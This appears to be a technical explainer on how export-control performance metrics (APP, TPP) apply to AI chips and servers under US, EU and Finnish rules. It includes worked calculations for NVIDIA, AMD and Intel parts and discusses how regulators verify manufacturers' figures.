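| Matrix units included, GPUs at 0.9 | 245 WT | 486 WT | 129 WT | 2,160 WT |
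| Emulation included, weight 0.3 | Over the limit without it | Over the limit without it | About 2,950 WT | 4,320 WT |

The second row follows the best-supported reading. The eight-GPU H100 server and the Rubin rack are over the limit in every row, so their exporters don't need to settle any of these disputes. The four-GPU H100 server is below the limit only if the exporter leaves out the matrix units and uses the lower weight.

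The GB300 rack's classification is uncertain. Using a weight of 0.9, including emulation, or slightly raising the CPU clock speed would each put it over the limit. Without its CPUs, the rack is far below the limit, but leaving them out is hard to justify because CPUs count if they share memory with the GPUs, and NVIDIA designed these to do so.

Revisions to the list have also changed the answer. The 4A003 limit used to be 29 WT, which even the GB300 rack's GPUs alone would have exceeded by 1 WT.

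### Published figures and classifications

Tom's Hardware seems to have published the only APP for a comparable AI system. It calculated 241.2 WT for four H100s, using 67 trillion operations per second for each GPU and a weight of 0.9. The article draws on information from NVIDIA, but the calculation is a journalist's illustration, not an official classification. With a weight of 0.3, the same four GPUs have an APP of 80.4 WT, which is still above the limit, as the article concluded.

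Readers can easily mistake WT for a measure of 32-bit speed. Tom's Hardware did so after the US government published corrections to its chip controls in April 2024 that mentioned the 70 WT limit. It reported that the rules now covered the RTX 4090D, a graphics card for the Chinese market with a 32-bit rate of 73.5 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA then explained that APP covers 64-bit arithmetic and applies to computer systems with shared memory, not to individual GPUs. The card's 64-bit rate is 1.15 trillion operations per second, which would contribute about 0.35 WT to a computer, or 1 WT at the higher weight.

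Customers can look up the control entry for an NVIDIA part number in the company's online tool, *Export Regulations*. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that the classification is correct and leaves responsibility with the user. AMD's list of APP values covers only its EPYC server processors, and Intel's list covers Intel processors. So for a complete AI server, an exporter can look up the APP values of the CPUs but has to calculate the GPUs' contribution.

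### Whether APP still serves its original purpose

A defender of APP could reply that none of this is a fault, because officials designed the measure for scientific simulation. On this view, the GB300 rack should have a low APP, because NVIDIA built it for AI and gave up most of its 64-bit speed. The defender could add that governments can control AI hardware through other entries.

The Rubin rack fits this argument well. It has plenty of 64-bit hardware, a very high APP and customers who want it for simulation. Lockwood, in notes on the chip, counts two major supercomputers for traditional modelling and simulation that will use it, including Blue Lion. The officials of 2006 had this sort of machine in mind.

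The reply is less convincing for the H100 server. In 2006 the Bureau wanted to control special-order machines and release mass-market ones. NVIDIA advertises that thousands of customers use its DGX servers, mostly for AI. One of these servers has more than twice the permitted APP. It falls under 4A003 only because of its 64-bit circuits, which most buyers probably have little use for.

APP may also understate how useful the GB300 rack is for simulation, because it is based on peak 64-bit speed, while many simulations spend most of their time waiting for memory. An H100's peak 64-bit speed is about 48 times that of one of the rack's GPUs, but the newer GPU's memory is more than twice as fast, at about 8 trillion bytes per second. In theory, the newer GPU can add long lists of 64-bit numbers about 2.4 times as fast as an H100. It runs at about half the H100's speed when a program replaces the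 value in each cell of a grid with the average of that cell and its six neighbours, which takes seven 64-bit operations per cell.

Emulation also narrows the gap in programs with a lot of matrix multiplication. *Ozaki 2.5* looked at the matrices that arise in four kinds of scientific software, including quantum chemistry. In its model, emulation outperforms Blackwell Ultra's native hardware even for matrices with an average dimension of 32, which is small by AI standards. Emulation doesn't help with the averaging example, which has no matrix multiplication.

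## Calculating total processing performance for AI chips and the computers that contain them

The GB300 rack's APP is too close to 70 WT for a confident classification, but the rack is easy to classify by total processing performance (TPP). Each of its 72 GPUs has a TPP of about 60,000, and the limit for chips in the EU list of November 2025 is 6,000. A computer that contains even one such chip falls under a control entry, so the exporter doesn't have to resolve questions about weights, shared memory or CPU speed.

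### The formula

A technical note to the American chip entry, 3A090, defines TPP. The EU list from the European Commission (2025) uses the same formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

- MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second.
- The 2 follows the industry convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations.
- The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, A or B. The lengths of C and D don't matter.

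The exporter adds the results for all processing units on the chip. If the chip handles several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest TPP. If the chip can skip zeros, the exporter uses the dense rate.

NVIDIA's H100 has 528 matrix units, each of which can do 512 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, the calculation is:

1. **Multiply-accumulates.** 528 × 512 × 1.83 billion = 494.7 trillion per second.
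2. **Operations.** 2 × 494.7 = 989 trillion per second, which is NVIDIA's dense rate for 16-bit numbers.
3. **TPP.** 989 × 16 = 15,824.

That is more than three times the American limit of 4,800 and more than twice the EU's.

Data sheets normally give operations rather than multiply-accumulates, so the exporter skips the first two steps and multiplies the dense rate by the bit length. The limit of 6,000 corresponds to 375 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 750 trillion at 8 bits or 1,500 trillion at 4 bits.

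The EU text gives two examples of rates that meet the 6,000 limit, 750 trillion at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits, but the second is an error because 300 × 16 is only 4,800. The American limit is 4,800, so a drafter probably adapted the American examples and missed one. The entry itself sets the limit at 6,000, and an example in a note is a weak basis for reading it as lower.

### Why the bit length is in the formula

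Halving the bit length of the numbers usually lets a chip perform twice as many operations per second. Multiplying by the bit length cancels this out, so a chip gets about the same TPP whichever format its maker advertises. The next table compares the H100 with Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300 rack. Rates are for dense operations, in trillions per second.

| Bit length | H100 rate | H100 TPP | Blackwell Ultra rate | Blackwell Ultra TPP |
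|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67 | 4,288 | 1.4 | About 90 |
| 16 | 989 | 15,824 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | No 4-bit matrix units | – | 15,000 | 60,000 |

The H100's 16-bit and 8-bit results differ only because NVIDIA rounds its rates. Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate instead of twice, so its TPP is 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8 bits. An exporter who calculated TPP only at 16 bits would report 40,000 instead of 60,000. This error would not change the chip's classification, but one of the same size could make a smaller chip appear to fall below a limit that it exceeds.

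The two GPUs rank in opposite order on TPP and APP. Blackwell Ultra has nearly four times the H100's TPP but contributes about a fiftieth as much to APP.

CTP adjusted less steeply for bit length than TPP does. It counted a 16-bit operation as half a 64-bit one, while TPP counts it as a quarter.

### Getting the right rate from a data sheet

The most likely mistake is to use the sparse rate. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. That figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, so the dense rate is half that, 1,676 trillion, and the TPP is 1,676 × 4 = 6,704. An exporter who multiplied the advertised figure by 4 would get 13,408, and one who also assumed it was for 8-bit numbers would get 26,816.

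Doubling a rate that already counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations also makes the TPP twice as high as it should be. When one TPP figure for a chip is exactly twice another, the higher figure usually comes from one of these two mistakes.

Some chips can multiply numbers of different bit lengths, in which case the longer input sets the bit length used to calculate TPP. For example, AI developers often store a model's weights in 4 bits to save memory but keep the data flowing through the model in 16 bits. If a chip can multiply the two directly at 500 trillion operations per second, the TPP is 8,000 (500 × 16), not 2,000 (500 × 4). In some 4-bit formats, including NVIDIA's, each group of 16 numbers also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per number. The notes don't mention shared factors, but the natural reading is that the bit length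 is still 4, because the factor belongs to the group and not to either input of a single multiplication.

Clock speed causes less trouble for TPP than for APP, because under the EU note the exporter uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure as the theoretical maximum. The rated speed of the H100's ordinary 64-bit units implies a clock speed of 1.98 GHz, and the chip's TPP would be about 17,100 if its matrix units also ran at that speed. The exporter instead uses the manufacturer's claimed rate of 989 trillion operations per second.

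This shortcut works only if the maker claims a rate. Intel's Xeon 6980P, a server processor with 128 cores, has a small matrix unit in each core that can do 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers. The processor would have a TPP of about 4,200 at its base frequency of 2.0 GHz, or about 6,700 at 3.2 GHz, its boost speed with all cores busy. Processors often slow down for heavy matrix work, so an exporter can't tell from the headline clock speeds which figure is right and would need a matrix rate from Intel. If the chip's TPP reached 6,000, any server with this processor would fall under the EU's computer entry, including servers not used for AI.

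### Which processing units count

Under the notes, the exporter must add up the TPP of all processing units on a chip, but the notes don't define "processing unit". GPUs have ordinary arithmetic units as well as matrix units, and some chips exceed a limit only if the exporter counts both kinds.

NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, exceeds the EU limit only when its matrix units and ordinary units are counted together. The matrix units do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, well below the limit. The ordinary units do another 78 trillion, which adds 1,248 and brings the total to 6,240.

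American practice supports counting only the matrix units. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, introduced case-by-case review of licence applications to send certain chips to China and Macau. Chips qualify if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names AMD's MI325X as an example in the rule. That chip's matrix units do 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 20,912. Counting its ordinary units would add more than 5,000 and put it far over the limit, so officials can't have included them. European authorities don't have to follow an American reading, but they would apply the same formula.

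Large chips often consist of several pieces of silicon in one package, such as Blackwell Ultra, which has two. Because the control lists treat a multichip integrated circuit as a kind of integrated circuit, the exporter adds up the processing units on all the pieces. For example, two pieces with a TPP of 4,000 each make one chip with a TPP of 8,000.

### The American, Finnish and EU texts

The first American version, of October 2022, controlled chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also reached 4,800 in a calculation much like TPP. NVIDIA kept some chips for China outside the control by lowering their transfer rate. A year after the first version, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the control's text with two simpler paragraphs, which dropped the transfer-rate threshold and added a lower TPP limit for chips with high performance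 for their size.

Finland adopted its own entry after the United States had made this change, but the Finnish text resembles the older US version. Aalto University's *National control list* is an unofficial English translation of the Finnish list in force since 15 September 2024. Entry 3A901.c covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more and an aggregate transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more.

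The EU followed in November 2025 with entry 3A501.a.16, one of the entries it adopted without unanimous agreement in the multilateral regimes. The entry uses Finland's figure of 6,000 and the US definition of TPP, but has no transfer-rate test.

| | United States | Finland, 2024 | EU, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for chips | 3A090 | 3A901.c | 3A501.a.16 |
| Entry for computers | 4A090 | 4A902 | 4A507 |
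| TPP limit | 4,800, or less for chips with high performance for their size | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Transfer rate | No test since October 2023 | 600 gigabytes per second or more | No test |
| Bit length | Longest input to the multiplication | Longest input or output | Longest input to the multiplication |
| Analogue circuits | No rule | Operations × 8 | No rule |

To find the transfer rate, the exporter adds up the speeds of the chip's connections to other chips, in both directions, but leaves out connections to volatile memory (memory that loses its contents without power). This excludes the connection to the very fast memory next to an AI chip. The H100's direct links to other GPUs carry 900 gigabytes per second and its connection to the server carries 128, for a total of 1,028. Manufacturers sometimes give the speed in one direction only, which has to be doubled. For example, a chip with 16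 links that each carry 20 gigabytes per second each way has a one-way total of 320 and a transfer rate of 640.

The transfer-rate test was reasonable because training a large model means splitting the work over many chips that constantly exchange results, and a fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time idle. But many trained models can run on a single fast chip, and the test leaves that use uncontrolled.

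The differences between the texts affect widely used products. In this table, TPP follows the American and EU definition, and the transfer rates include each chip's connection to its server or PC.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | US chip entry | EU entry of November 2025 | Finnish entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes | No | Depends on the bit length |
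| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 | Yes | No | No |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 128 | Yes | Yes | No |
| H100 | 15,824 | 1,028 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | Over 1,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three texts cover current data-centre GPUs by a wide margin. They differ on older data-centre chips and fast graphics cards. The two RTX cards have no direct links to other GPUs, so the Finnish entry wouldn't cover them even if they were ten times as fast.

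### Does the output count?

A chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers usually keeps its running total in 32 bits, because thousands of small rounding errors would otherwise build up. Under the American and EU notes, the length of the total does not affect the bit length of an operation, but the Finnish text defines that bit length as the "highest bit length of any input or output of that operation".

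For a multiply-accumulate with a 32-bit total, the Finnish bit length would be 32, whatever the length of the numbers it multiplies:

| Chip and input length | Rate (trillions per second) | TPP by multiplication input | TPP with a 32-bit output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16 bits | 312 | 4,992 | 9,984 |
| H100, 16 bits | 989 | 15,824 | 31,648 |
| H100, 8 bits | 1,979 | 15,832 | 63,328 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4 bits | 15,000 | 60,000 | 480,000 |

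Counting the output in the bit length makes the rating depend heavily on the number format again, which the bit length is meant to prevent. Compared with the other definition, it quadruples the H100's rating at 8 bits but only doubles it at 16 bits.

The Finnish text also allows a reading in between. It counts the individual additions and multiplications that make up a matrix operation, and each of these could have its own bit length. If half of the A100's operations are 16-bit multiplications and the other half are 32-bit additions, its TPP is 156 × 16 + 156 × 32 = 7,488, which is still above 6,000.

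The authorities may not have intended this. The text's example is a chip with two processors, each doing 200 trillion operations per second "at 16 bits". It multiplies their combined rate by 16 to get 6,400 and does not mention a longer output, which suggests the drafters meant the number format given on a data sheet. But an example can't override a definition that expressly includes outputs, so an exporter in Finland with a chip like the A100 should ask the licensing authority.

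*EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reports that Finland's contribution to the EU's July 2026 compilation still covered GPUs, TPUs and related computers. The Finnish entry adds to the EU's controls for analogue chips and for chips whose TPP reaches 6,000 only when calculated from their outputs, but not for ordinary digital chips whose TPP is 6,000 or more when calculated from the multiplication inputs.

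### Chips that don't work like GPUs

Most of the extra detail in the Finnish entry deals with unusual designs. It sorts a chip's circuits into three groups and adds up their TPP if no single group reaches the limit.

The first group is processors that execute machine instructions, such as GPUs. The second is digital "primitive computational units". Aalto University's translation defines such a unit as having at least one input and at least one output, with or without adjustable weights. Examples include multiply-accumulate circuits and artificial neurons. Units that help to execute machine instructions belong to the first group, so the second mainly covers chips in which data flows through fixed arithmetic circuits, such as multipliers built into the memory.

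Such a unit counts as performing 2N − 1 operations each time it updates an output from N inputs. An artificial neuron with four inputs and a weight for each does four multiplications and three additions, which matches the seven operations given by 2 × 4 − 1. But the definition counts each adjustable weight as another input, so N is 8 and the neuron counts as performing 15 operations. Read literally, the rule gives this kind of chip about twice the rating of a GPU that does the same work. Another note takes the rate to be the highest one the manufacturer claims, and the manufacturer would probably use the lower count in its brochure. It is unclear from the text which note prevails.

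The third group is analogue units, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. They have no bit length, so the Finnish text multiplies their operations by 8. An analogue chip therefore needs 750 trillion operations per second to reach the limit. Eight bits is a fair guess at the precision of such circuits, although a very imprecise circuit gets the same rating as a precise one of equal speed.

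The EU chip entry covers only chips with digital processing units, so it excludes purely analogue AI chips, however fast they are. The EU computer entry includes digital and hybrid computers but, unlike the Finnish entry, doesn't mention analogue ones. This gap is small for now because few companies sell fast analogue AI chips.

The EU entry is also under the heading "general purpose integrated circuits", while the Finnish note names application-specific chips. The maker of a chip for a single customer's AI models might argue that the chip isn't general-purpose. This argument looks weak, because the older entry 3A001 has the same heading and lists some custom circuits under it.

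### The EU version in force since November 2026

The EU has since changed the chip entry. *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (Bollhalder, 2026) identifies the act that the Commission adopted on 14 September 2026 as C(2026) 6323. Exporters may also find it as Regulation 2026/2288.

According to AEB, the regulation expanded the list of integrated circuits under 3A501. The Brussels Times describes the additions as electronic assemblies and some advanced computing chips, including chips with one or more digital processing units. The 2025 text already covered chips with such units if their TPP was 6,000 or more, so the new chips presumably either have a lower TPP and meet some other condition, or are of a different kind.

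None of these summaries gives a new TPP limit or reports that the Commission removed the old one. A company exporting an H100 can reasonably expect to still need a licence. For an A100 or an RTX 4090, which the 2025 text did not cover, the company has to check the new wording of 3A501 and 4A507 before concluding that neither entry applies.

### Computers that contain a listed chip

Entry 4A507 of the 2025 list covers computers, assemblies and parts that have at least one chip from entry 3A501.a.16 inside them. The American and Finnish computer entries work the same way. The exporter compares each chip in the computer with the chip limit, and the computer is controlled if at least one chip reaches it.

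This removes most of the difficulties of classifying a system by APP. Under APP, the exporter of the 576 accelerators in eight racks could have to count none, eight or 72 of them together, depending on how they were shipped. If the accelerators are H100s, they fall under a control entry in all five ways of shipping them. Loose chips fall under 3A501.a.16, and boards, servers and racks fall under 4A507. The exporter can't avoid control by shipping servers separately, replacing fast links with an ordinary network or leaving half the slots empty.

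Checking is also easier, because an official can compare a parts list with the chip makers' data sheets without knowing how the machine's memory works. A smuggler can lie about the parts, but a wrong parts list is easier to expose than a wrong calculation.

Controls on a computer can also cover related software and technology, such as design files. Under the EU's 4D001.a, software specially designed to develop or produce a 4A507 computer needs a licence whatever the computer's APP. The limit of 24 WT applies only to software outside that paragraph. Entry 4E001.a controls technology "required" to develop, produce or use the computer, again whatever its APP. Finland's national list is narrower because it has a technology entry for its AI computers, but its Category 4 software entry covers only software for quantum computing equipment.

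US law requires an additional step because many AI servers also contain encryption, which can place them in Category 5 instead of 4A090. The .z paragraphs that the Bureau added in 2023 cover such machines. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives 5A002.z and 5A992.z as examples.

American licence applications for AI hardware must state the aggregate TPP of each item, which the applicant calculates by adding up the TPP of the item's chips, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,592, and a GB300 rack has 4,320,000. Officials can see from these figures how much computing power is leaving the country, but the aggregate does not affect whether a machine falls under 4A090.

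### What this method misses

The 2025 version of 4A507 controls a computer if it contains a listed chip, regardless of how many chips it has. Suppose a company builds a rack of 72 accelerators, each with a TPP of 5,900, and joins them with links as fast as those in the GB300 rack. Together they have a TPP of 424,800, about the same as 27 H100s, but the rack falls outside 4A507 because each chip is below 6,000. If the accelerators have no 64-bit circuits, the rack's APP comes only from its CPUs and would probably be under 70 WT. A gaming PC with one RTX 5090 has less than a sixtieth of the rack's TPP, but it falls under 4A507 because the RTX 5090 is a listed chip.

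The buyer of the unlisted rack needs more chips, electricity and network equipment than a buyer of H100s, and splitting a model over more chips usually wastes some of their speed. A chip limit therefore makes a large system more expensive to build but doesn't prevent it. A buyer with enough money and electricity can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, much as buyers of ordinary PCs did under CTP.

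Better connections would make such a system more useful, but none of the three texts controls slower chips on that basis. The EU and American limits do not depend on transfer rate, and Finland considers it only for chips that already reach 6,000.

The EU could close the gap by adding up the TPP of all the chips in a computer, but officials and exporters would again have to decide where one computer ends and the next begins. The United States has kept the simple rule for classification and added separate controls on how the equipment will be used.

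One of these concerns supercomputers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted certain items intended for a supercomputer in China, including items that its new chip entry didn't cover. The definition, quoted in KPMG (2022), is a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 thousand trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 thousand trillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. Unlisted chips can also be combined to reach it, so this control covers some systems that a chip limit misses. But the definition doesn't count 16-bit or shorter arithmetic. If the 5,900-TPP accelerator did 40 trillion 32-bit operations per second, 5,000 of them would make a supercomputer. If its designer removed the 32-bit circuits as well, a system built from these accelerators wouldn't meet the definition,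 however many it contained.

The newer control, of November 2026, uses TPP and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that listed chips or computers will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. (Readers who search the rule for "artificial intelligence" will find little, because an executive order replaced the term with "Super Intelligence", or SI.)

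The threshold of 12 million TPP equals the combined TPP of about 758 H100s or exactly 200 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. A 201st Blackwell Ultra GPU would exceed it, as would three GB300 racks, which hold 216 of these GPUs. The threshold is low compared with the TPP of the largest AI clusters.

This control covers only equipment that already falls under the chip and computer entries or their .z counterparts, so a data centre full of unlisted accelerators is not covered. It also again requires deciding what counts as one system, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 400 H100s each, both serving the same Chinese company, exceed the threshold only if they are counted together. The firm advises operators to check whether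 their sites might count as one, and suggests that companies submit comments on both the threshold and how sites are added together.

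## Establishing a system's real performance: who supplies the figures and who can check them

An official needs a performance figure for each chip, whether a limit applies to one chip or to a whole data centre, and that figure nearly always comes from the chip's manufacturer. The exporter copies it from a data sheet, and the licensing authority usually sees the same one. Checking the figure independently requires the chip itself, software that runs on it and a fair amount of engineering skill.

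### Who supplies the figure

Exporters usually classify their own goods. According to *Export authorisations for dual-use items*, a guide for companies from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, the exporter must find out whether a product is controlled, and the manufacturer can classify its own products because it knows them best. The European Commission offers a correlation table to help companies find the right control number, but AEB notes that the table isn't legally binding.

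An exporter that didn't make the chip depends on the maker's figures, which often come without a guarantee. AMD provides its APP values "as is" and warns that firmware upgrades, among other changes, may make its information inaccurate. (Firmware is the built-in software that controls a device's hardware.)

One table in AMD's April 2026 list seems to contain an error. It gives 0.5146 WT for the EPYC 7742, an older 64-core server processor. At 16 operations per cycle and a maximum of 3.4 GHz, the formula gives 64 × 16 × 3.4 × 0.3/1,000 = 1.0445 WT. The table lists that value for the EPYC 7302, which has only 16 cores. It also gives different values for the 7502 and the 7502P, although in AMD's other tables the P version always has the same value as the standard version. The values have probably been entered in the wrong rows. None of these processors comes near 70 WT, but an exporter who used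 the table for a server with two 7742s would report about half the correct APP.

An exporter who is unsure can ask the authority for a ruling, which in Finland has cost €190 since January 2025. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs compares the product's technical specifications with the EU and national lists. It also checks any sanctions lists the exporter names. The ruling settles how the law applies to the specifications but doesn't establish that they are true.

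### Why the law prefers a claimed maximum

Like the EU note, the Finnish note, in Aalto University's translation, defines a chip's theoretical maximum as the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A slide in Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* describes a theoretical peak as the speed a vendor is "guaranteed never to exceed".

A measurement gives only a lower bound on a chip's performance, because a better program might run faster. If a chip does 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second in a test, its TPP is at least 12,800, which is over both the American and the EU limit. If it does 250 trillion, its TPP is at least 4,000, and the test doesn't show whether the chip is over either limit.

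The two kinds of figure can lead to opposite classifications of the same chip. At the speeds that large training runs commonly achieve, an H100 could have any of these ratings:

| Basis for the rating | 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | TPP | Over the EU limit of 6,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's claimed dense rate | 989 | 15,824 | Yes |
| A program that reaches half the peak | About 495 | About 7,900 | Yes |
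| A program that reaches a third of the peak | About 330 | About 5,300 | No |

Errors in a brochure tend to overstate a chip's speed, so they are unlikely to make a chip above the control threshold appear to be below it. Makers want customers to see a high speed and have little reason to understate it, unless a lower figure would let them sell to more countries. Some chips have no brochure.

### Testing chips before they leave for China

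The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now makes measurements a condition for case-by-case review of chips bound for China and Macau. The applicant must declare the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch or an earlier shipment. Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory must confirm the declared performance figures, normally by testing a sample it selects itself.

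The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and earn nothing from the export except its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters who used it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another laboratory.

The laboratory has to confirm that each figure is at or below the declared value. An ordinary speed test can't show that, because real programs fall short of a chip's peak performance, so a chip above the cut-off could still test below it. The total processing performance (TPP) of AMD's MI325X is only 0.4% below the cut-off, a much smaller margin than that shortfall.

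A better method is to check each number used to calculate the peak separately. For an H100, the laboratory could count the working matrix units (528), time a short program that keeps one unit busy with data already on the chip (512 multiply-accumulates per cycle), and find the highest clock speed the chip can be set to.

A laboratory's tests could produce a higher TPP than NVIDIA's claimed rate implies. NVIDIA's rates for the H100's matrix units and ordinary units imply different clock speeds, and the H200, which qualifies for case-by-case review, has the same arithmetic units. If a laboratory found that the H200's matrix units also ran at the higher of those speeds, it would calculate a TPP of about 17,100 instead of roughly 15,800. The chip would still qualify, but the laboratory could hardly certify the lower figure as a maximum. The rule doesn't prescribe a test method, so two laboratories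 might handle this differently.

### When the data sheet isn't enough

Some companies design accelerators only for their own data centres and publish little about them. The legal test is still the chip's theoretical maximum performance, but outsiders can't establish that from published claims. The designer's engineering documents would establish it, and a licensing authority can refuse to decide an application until it has them. If the designer is abroad and won't cooperate, someone has to obtain a chip. A laboratory can open the package, photograph the circuits and count the repeated arithmetic blocks. To find the clock speed, it needs a working chip and the software to run it, and the designer may never have released that software.

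Chipmakers routinely disable part of a chip, often because a few units came out of the factory faulty, so the full design can have a higher TPP than the version sold. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks with four matrix units each, but NVIDIA sells the main version with 132 blocks enabled. If all 144 ran at the same speed, the chip's TPP would be about 17,260 instead of 15,824.

A maker can disable units permanently by blowing fuses (tiny links on the chip) or reversibly through firmware. The Finnish entry covers chips "having or being programmable to have" a TPP of 6,000 or more. On a natural reading, the total includes units that firmware can turn back on but not those disabled by blown fuses. But the drafters may have been thinking only of field-programmable chips, which the entry also mentions. The 2006 American guide to APP was more lenient about capacity that only the manufacturer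 or its agent could enable.

The best evidence on whether a disabled unit can be unlocked is the maker's description of the lock. An outside laboratory can test the chip as delivered and try to unlock the unit. Success would prove that it can be unlocked, but the maker may be able to unlock it even if the laboratory can't.

Software can also make a chip faster after export, but this doesn't always change its rating. A better program gets closer to the chip's peak performance without changing its TPP, while firmware that allows a higher clock speed raises both. A chip with a TPP of 5,800 would reach the EU limit if its clock ran about 3.5% faster.

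Makers test their chips at several speeds before deciding how to sell them, so their records would show how much faster a chip could run than its rated speed. A laboratory can look for the same limit by raising the clock speed, unless the firmware prevents it. The American duty to explain changed specifications helps only when the company applies for another licence, but a customer might download new firmware years after the sale. Keys that unlock features need a separate check under American rules, because the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its controls on certain software keys in December 2024.

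A foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies, may not know how fast a custom chip is. It works from a design file sent by the chip's designer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse that file, and working out performance from a design file is difficult anyway. Only the designer then has all the information about the chip's performance, and sometimes the designer also has the most to gain from giving a false figure.

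One alternative is to use features that anyone can see. A list from the Council of the European Union (2025) includes custom chips whose function is unknown, or whose manufacturer doesn't know the control status of the equipment they will go into. Such a chip falls under the entry if it has more than 144 terminals, the electrical contacts on the package. A current server processor has several thousand. An inspector can count contacts with a magnifying glass, but can infer very little about speed from the number.

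Assemblies often combine chips from several makers. Under the EU's computer entry, an official can usually classify an assembly from the data sheet for its fastest chip. To calculate APP, however, the official needs a figure for every processor that shares memory, and perhaps only the company that designed the system has all of them.

Packages that contain several pieces of silicon are harder to check, because one company may make the pieces and another may join them. The Bureau describes how a customer could order a piece with just few enough transistors to avoid suspicion, then have a packaging company build it into a product that exceeds the limit. The packaging company's evidence is worth more than the foundry's because the foundry never sees the finished product.

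### A presumption based on transistors

The United States first dealt with unreliable figures by giving foundries a warning sign to look for. From October 2023, a foundry had to investigate further if a product contained more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory next to an AI chip. If it couldn't resolve its doubts, it was supposed to ask the Bureau for an opinion or apply for a licence. The Bureau later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, which the warning sign didn't cover, could also exceed the performance limit.

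In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to facts that a designer can't easily misstate. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it uses, and it can establish the transistor count together with the packaging company. If either company exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors (which rise above the chip's surface), it must now presume that the chip is a data-centre chip over the American limit. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

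- The designer has the Bureau's approval or meets its conditions for "authorized" status. The Bureau initially approved 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Tesla.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a second approved list, initially with 24 names, attests to the same thing.

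If the package has no high-bandwidth memory, the permitted count rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The company multiplies the area of each piece of silicon by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, so nobody has to count actual transistors. With a process that fits 100 million, a piece of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors and passes, but two such pieces in one package count as 50 billion and fail.

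The Bureau considers a chip below the cut-off of 30 billion transistors very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, but the margin looks thin. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,824, so a chip with the same proportions would reach the American performance limit of 4,800 with about 24 billion. The official method would probably give that chip a higher count, because it assumes the greatest density the process allows, which real designs rarely reach. This might push the chip over 30 billion. Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion transistors and a TPP of 60,000, so a small chip with its proportions would need only about 17 billion to reach 4,800 and could well stay below the cut-off. Such a chip would still need a licence wherever the performance limit applies, but the foundry would no longer have to presume that it did.

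The presumption mainly affects foundries that ship chips to designers and packaging companies. It doesn't apply to finished computers classified under 4A090. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, confirms that the January 2025 rule remains in effect, unlike a broader rule on AI chips from the same month.

### Naming Huawei's chips

A company that is offered a Chinese accelerator may have no reliable data sheet and no contact with the foundry. For such cases, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that meet the parameters of 3A090, but it gives no TPP for any of them.

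General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, use or service an item if they know that someone has broken American export rules in connection with it. The Bureau argues that Chinese companies probably design such chips with American software, or have them made on equipment that depends on American technology. In either case, sending the design to the foundry, or the finished chips back to the designer, would have required an American licence. The Bureau considers it likely that the companies had none, so anyone who uses the chips, inside or outside the United States, risks a penalty.

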